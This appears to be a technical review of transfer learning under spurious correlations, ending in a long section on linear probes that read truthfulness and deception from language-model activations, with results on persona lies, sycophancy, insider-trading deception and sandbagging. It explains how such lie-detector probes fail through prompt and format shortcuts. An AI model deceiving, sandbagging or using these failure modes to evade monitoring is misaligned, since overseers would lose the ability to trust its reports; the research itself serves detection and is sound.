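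Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, allow the label's probability to change. They give the source a share u of the total training weight and the target the rest. Let p(x) be how common an input is, and let the margin m(x) be twice the probability of label 1, minus 1. The training mixture favours label 1 at x if

(1 − u)·p_T(x)·m_T(x) + u·p_S(x)·m_S(x) > 0.

In their example, label 1 has a probability of 0.55 in the target and 0.80 in the source. If the two are weighted equally and the input is equally common in both, label 1 has a probability of 0.675 in the mixture. The margin between the two labels rises from 0.10 to 0.35, so a classifier needs fewer examples to learn the correct answer.

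If the probability in the source is 0.20 instead, the mixture's probability is 0.375, and a classifier that learns the mixture perfectly gives the wrong answer for the target. Chen and Feng show that the answer flips once u exceeds 1/(1 + r), where r is the size of the source's term p·m divided by that of the target's. Here r is 0.60/0.10 = 6, so the source can have at most one seventh of the weight, or 14%. If this kind of input is three times as common in the source, the limit drops to 5%.

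In the earlier Gaussian model, let μ = σ = 1 (μ is again the mean of the core feature), with clearly visible clusters and a ρ of 0.9 in the source and 0.1 in the target. Over water, the best boundary is then at −1.10 in the source and +1.10 in the target. Source labels therefore favour the wrong answer for the target only for ambiguous birds between these values. Pooling 950 source examples with 50 target examples gives a mixture with a ρ of 0.86, and the best classifier for that mixture misclassifies 42% of target examples. Giving the source and target sets equal total weight reduces this to 16%, the same error as a rule that ignores the background. The best classifier for the target misclassifies only 7%.

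Source labels can also hurt performance on the target without changing which label the mixture favours. Chen and Feng compare a source whose margin is three times the target's with one whose margin is half the target's and points the other way. When source and target are weighted equally, both mixtures favour the target's label everywhere, but the opposing source cancels most of the penalty for a mistake. An excess loss of 0.05 on the mixture can therefore mean an excess loss of up to 0.20 on the target with the opposing source, but at most 0.025 with the other.

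More source data have limited value if the source's boundary is tilted relative to the target's. For one class of such problems, Chen and Feng find that m source examples are worth about

m·s² / (1 + m·τ²)

target examples, up to constants, where s is the strength of the source signal in the target's direction and τ limits the tilt. With s = 1 and τ = 0.1, 100 source examples count as 50 and 10,000 count as 99. The value never exceeds 100, because different targets are compatible with the same source, and only target data can distinguish them. Chen and Feng therefore use some of the target examples to check whether the source helps.

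If the source labels are systematically reversed, the engineer can reverse them again, but re-weighting cannot achieve the same result. Chen and Feng prove that, on one class of problems with reversed labels, a support vector machine (a max-margin classifier) trained on the original labels with non-negative weights can have an exponentially larger error than the best method.

### What to carry over, and what to check first

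Carrying over the description of the clusters is safer than carrying over their association with the labels. If water is associated with label 1 in the source but label 0 in the target, TOFU can still separate water from land within each target label, and minimizing the worst cluster's loss counteracts the association in either direction. Labels borrowed from the source would move the boundary the wrong way in this case, but they are worth using when target examples confirm that the association is similar.

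Carrying over the clusters still requires the two tasks to share a shortcut. Bao and colleagues argue that this is common, citing gender bias across many language tasks and geographical bias across several image collections. They acknowledge that TOFU doesn't apply if the tasks have no bias in common. An engineer should therefore look for four kinds of evidence:

- The feature's relation to the source label changes between recorded environments. Otherwise, the errors in step 2 cannot separate it from the core features.
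- The transferred clusters correspond to the same feature in the target, which the engineer can check by viewing a few dozen examples from each.
- The feature is associated with the target label in training, and both clusters occur within each label, so that no group is empty.
- An ordinary target classifier does worse on examples that conflict with the association. With 20 held-out examples in a group and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, enough to notice a failure as large as the one on Waterbirds.

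Bao and colleagues assume that the target label doesn't depend on the feature, and the engineer also has to know that this is true. If a bird data set were the source for the earlier wetland task, all four checks could succeed, and TOFU would then train the wetland classifier to ignore the water.

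## A test case: classifiers that read truthfulness from a language model

A linear probe is a simple classifier whose input is a language model's internal activations. As the model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers record such a list, h, for many texts whose labels they know, such as true and false statements or honest and deceptive answers, and fit a score

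s(h) = w·h + b.

Training a probe doesn't change the language model, so the probe is a new last layer on fixed features, as in deep feature reweighting. Its training examples determine which of those features it uses.

Examples in such a data set can cluster by topic, format or the persona assigned to the model in the prompt. If every honest example follows one prompt and every deceptive example follows another, a probe can fit the labels by detecting which prompt was used.

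Most of the results below are AUROC values for ranking true examples above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 0 is a completely reversed ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on b, so it can't show whether the boundary is displaced. In one test in *Truth is Universal* (2024), a probe's scores separated true statements about cities from false ones perfectly, but its threshold was wrong, so it classified about 200 false statements as true. On other data sets, the direction itself was wrong.

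### Statements with and without "not"

"The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" is true, and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa" is false. Plain statements like these are true exactly when the city and country match. Adding "not" reverses this. We can therefore treat the statements whose city and country match as a cluster, with a ρ of 1 among the plain statements and 0 among the negated ones.

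A small model shows what a probe learns from plain statements. Let τ be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. Suppose the activations are

h = m + τ·g + τ·p·q,

where m is an average and g and q are perpendicular directions. The product τ·p is +1 when city and country match. A probe that points from the average false statement to the average true one learns g + q from plain statements alone. On negated statements, it scores true ones above false ones by

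2(|g|² − |q|²),

which is negative if q is longer than g. With equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the q terms cancel and the probe learns g.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes that Marks and Tegmark published in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) with a classifier that uses only a statement's wording. After training on plain statements about cities, the probes classified 75% of negated ones correctly on Llama-2-13B and 37% on Llama-2-70B. The wording classifier got 35% right. After training on both formats, the probes reached 96% and 99% on the two models for negated statements about a new topic, Spanish translations. The wording classifier got 50%, so wording cannot explain the probes' success there. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that training on both formats with Qwen3-32B gave an AUROC of 1.0 among plain statements and 1.0 among negated ones.

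Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from common belief. To separate them, the training set would need false statements that many people believe and true statements that few people believe.

### Prompts that give the label away

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, attribute probe failures to spurious correlations. They gave three language models 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. For each question, they collected one answer the model gave as an ordinary assistant and one it gave in the persona, 8,916 in all. They call an answer a lie if it contradicts the model's answer as an assistant.

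The prompt predicts the label perfectly in these data, because every lie follows a persona prompt and every honest answer follows the assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which both answers follow the same persona prompt. They also built a test of compliance, in which questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" come with an instruction to use square brackets, and only the wrong answer follows that instruction.

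The table gives AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B. Its last row is the probe that von Klinski and colleagues propose.

| Training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
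| True statements after an order to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| True statements after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers after an order to be honest or deceptive, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Plain and negated statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the first two rows, the prompt could not predict the label during training, and sharing the persona prompt hardly changed the scores. In the next three rows, the prompt matched the label, and the scores fell by 0.10 to 0.57. Two of those three probes were trained only on true statements, so they could not learn to distinguish true statements from false ones. The pattern is less regular on other models. On Gemma 4 31B, the score of the probe in the first row fell from 0.672 to 0.215.

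The drop might have come from showing the model answers it would not have written after that prompt. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant prompt, where the lie is the unfamiliar answer. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991, so unfamiliar text alone cannot explain its score of 0.328.

Comparing the first and last rows comes closest to testing the effect of crossing labels with clusters. The new probe's training set adds yes/no questions with orders such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer is "Yes". It includes both answers to each question, labelled by factual correctness. If a true statement counts as obeying a request to state a fact, truth and compliance match in all the training examples for the first row but in only two thirds for the last. The last row's training set is still some way from balanced, but the compliance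 score rose from 0.105 to 1.000. The new probe's training set also covers an extra topic, chemical symbols, but a version without it did equally well.

As von Klinski and colleagues say, the compliance result is unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove that confounder. The persona result is stronger evidence because the training set contains no personas. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on the compliance test and on similar tests of two other confounders, but 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

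### Transfer between domains

It is less clear that a shortcut explains poor transfer between topics. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a language model had answered a question correctly. They tested three models, each with up to 8 billion parameters, on seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge sets, but for most other pairs of sets, the transferred probe did much worse than one trained on the target set.

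The weights of most pairs of probes pointed in different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.5. When a penalty forced most weights to zero, most pairs shared fewer than 15% of their remaining features. A plot of the activations showed separate clusters for most tasks, and the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary. Training on six tasks and testing on the seventh didn't solve the problem, and neither did a more complex probe with 16 small networks.

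Azizian and colleagues conclude that truth has a different geometry in each task. They don't describe the failures as spurious correlation, and the visible task clusters are not evidence of it. When a training set contains only one task, the task is the same for every example, so it can't predict the label. Any shortcut would have to be another feature, such as the length of the answer. In a training set that pools several tasks, the task could become a shortcut if the model answers, for example, arithmetic questions correctly more often than obscure factual ones.

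Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found much better transfer on Llama-3.3-70B. They built data sets of definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. A probe trained on any one of the five did well on the others, but probes did poorly on two further sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55:

- In the sycophancy set, a user with expert credentials states an answer, and the model either abandons its own earlier answer to agree or already agreed.
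- In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and true and false statements follow.

A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored only about 0.28 on the five basic sets. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each domain as the best single-domain probe.

The score of 0.28 depends on how Ying and colleagues define a lie. In the expectation-inverted set, they count true statements as lies because the user expects false ones. A probe that learned to recognize factual truth from this set would learn it with the sign reversed and score below chance elsewhere. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that a below-chance result doesn't by itself show that the model has lost information about truth.

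Von Klinski and colleagues give such cases the opposite label, counting a false statement in a dishonest role as a lie. They treat factual truth as the core feature and compliance with the prompt as the shortcut, whereas Ying and colleagues include the user's expectations in their definition of honesty. As in the impossibility argument, we cannot determine from the activations which definition is right.

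A below-chance score can also be an accident, so evidence for a reversed shortcut requires a comparison with random directions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on the TruthfulQA question set scored between 0.18 and 0.33 on the HaluEval set for most models, which suggests a reversed shortcut. However, *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) obtained scores of 0.22 and 0.18 that were within the range of random directions on its data.

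### Why perpendicular probes can agree

Ying and colleagues also question whether perpendicular weights mean that two probes detect different things. They compare probes A and B by

w_Aᵀ·Σ·w_B / √((w_Aᵀ·Σ·w_A)·(w_Bᵀ·Σ·w_B)),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Activations vary mainly along fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions, so two sets of weights can differ in thousands of dimensions that hardly affect the scores. The probes for definitional and empirical truth have an ordinary cosine near zero, but transfer from one to the other has an AUROC of 0.99.

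The new measure accounts for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly by construction, because a probe trained on the test domain is nearly always correct on that domain, so another probe whose scores agree with it must also do well. The measure shows which probes agree but not why.

### Restricting the probe to some directions

If a probe mixes general features with shortcuts, removing the shortcut directions before training should help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on 231 role-play answers and tested them on three other kinds of deception. In the first, the model acts as a trader and reports on its use of insider information. In the second, it plays the same role but answers a direct question about that use. In the third,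 sandbagging, it deliberately does badly on some tasks.

They first computed the top 100 principal components of the training activations, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They then tried two ways of selecting a small subset of these components. One was a greedy search that repeatedly added the component that most improved the result on labelled target examples. The other used a language model to read the training examples at both ends of each component and judge whether the contrast would carry over to other kinds of deception.

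| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, direct question | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all features | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by the language model | 0.881 | – | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | – | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

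The greedy search needed only 8 to 15 components on average. Choosing the components with the largest variance did far worse on the report and sandbagging tests, so having fewer features is not enough. Choosing the ones the original probe weighted most heavily didn't help either.

Yoo and Skapars suggest that the original probe combined general signs of deception with spurious surface cues. For example, the language model gave a low rating to a component that contrasted medical leave with project updates, and a higher rating to one that contrasted denial with specific detail. But the greedy search chose the medical component for two of the three targets, so the descriptions don't reliably indicate which components transfer. Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the components cause the model's behaviour.

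Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose directions without using the labelled data sets. They had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, and asked each persona the same questions. They averaged the activations for each persona, computed the principal components of these averages, and trained probes on the first three components. They did the same with sycophantic personas and their opposites.

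Across five deception and five sycophancy data sets, these probes transferred better than ordinary ones for most pairs, but sometimes did worse on the data set they were trained on. Removing a shortcut would be expected to produce this trade-off, but so would removing useful features specific to one data set. Mahadik and Skapars cite spurious correlations as a motivation but don't identify a particular one. The sycophancy sets also formed two clusters, with good transfer within each and poor transfer between them. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such clusters reflect real differences in the model or the way they built the persona directions.

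### Three explanations of poor transfer

A probe may transfer poorly because it uses a cluster as a shortcut, because the model represents the concept differently in each domain, or because the probe had too few training examples. Training on examples of every label from every cluster can help separate these explanations, if the number of examples stays the same.

Suppose one training set has 500 honest answers after an assistant prompt and 500 lies after a persona prompt. A crossed set has 250 honest answers and 250 lies after each prompt. The table shows what each explanation predicts for probes trained on the crossed set.

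| Explanation | Prediction for the crossed set |
|---|---|
| Shortcut through the cluster | Better transfer, including to new prompts where the old association is reversed |
| Different representation in each domain | Good results in the training domains, but still poor results in a domain left out of training |
| Too few examples | Little improvement until the training set grows, even if it grows without crossing |

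The results on negation and compliance suggest that the probes learned a shortcut. Adding the missing combinations of label and format improved transfer to new topics and personas, and a shortage of examples alone would not explain why so many probes ranked the compliance answers in reverse. The comparison by von Klinski and colleagues is an imperfect test because they added a new question format along with the missing combinations.

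The all-domain probe's success is consistent with both a shortcut and different representations of truth across domains. If each domain had its own truth direction and varied little along the other domains' directions, a probe that summed these directions could work in every training domain. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that adding the weights of their seven probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks, and only slightly worse than training on the target task alone. The more important test is on a domain left out of training, where their probes did poorly.

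Ying and colleagues offer more direct evidence that representations differ. They erased the directions that predicted one kind of truth and retrained the probes. The retrained probes still worked in their own domains, but transferred to only some of the others. In a model fitted to these results, most of the information lies in directions shared by three to six domains. They conclude that a lack of diverse training data cannot fully explain the failures to transfer. They mention spurious features only as a risk that remains despite their efforts to limit it when generating their statements. Most of their basic sets have equal numbers of true and false statements, so the topic cannot predict the label in those sets, even after pooling.

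How well a probe transfers also depends on the language model. Probes trained on basic truths scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the version trained as an assistant. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that transfer from plain to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes for different types of deception were tested on Gemma-2-9B, and their scores were positively correlated for some pairs of probes and negatively correlated for others. This could be because the model represents those types of deception differently, or because the probes learned different shortcuts.

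A shortage of examples is most plausible as an explanation where the training sets were smallest. Yoo and Skapars had only 59 honest answers, and the data sets of Mahadik and Skapars had between 84 and 599 training examples, each with thousands of features. Limiting a probe to a few directions reduces overfitting as well as shortcuts, so their gains could come from both. The number of domains may matter as much as the number of examples. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which probes trained on a single data set lost about 25% accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 data sets transferred robustly. Six training tasks may have been too few for the probes of Azizian and colleagues.
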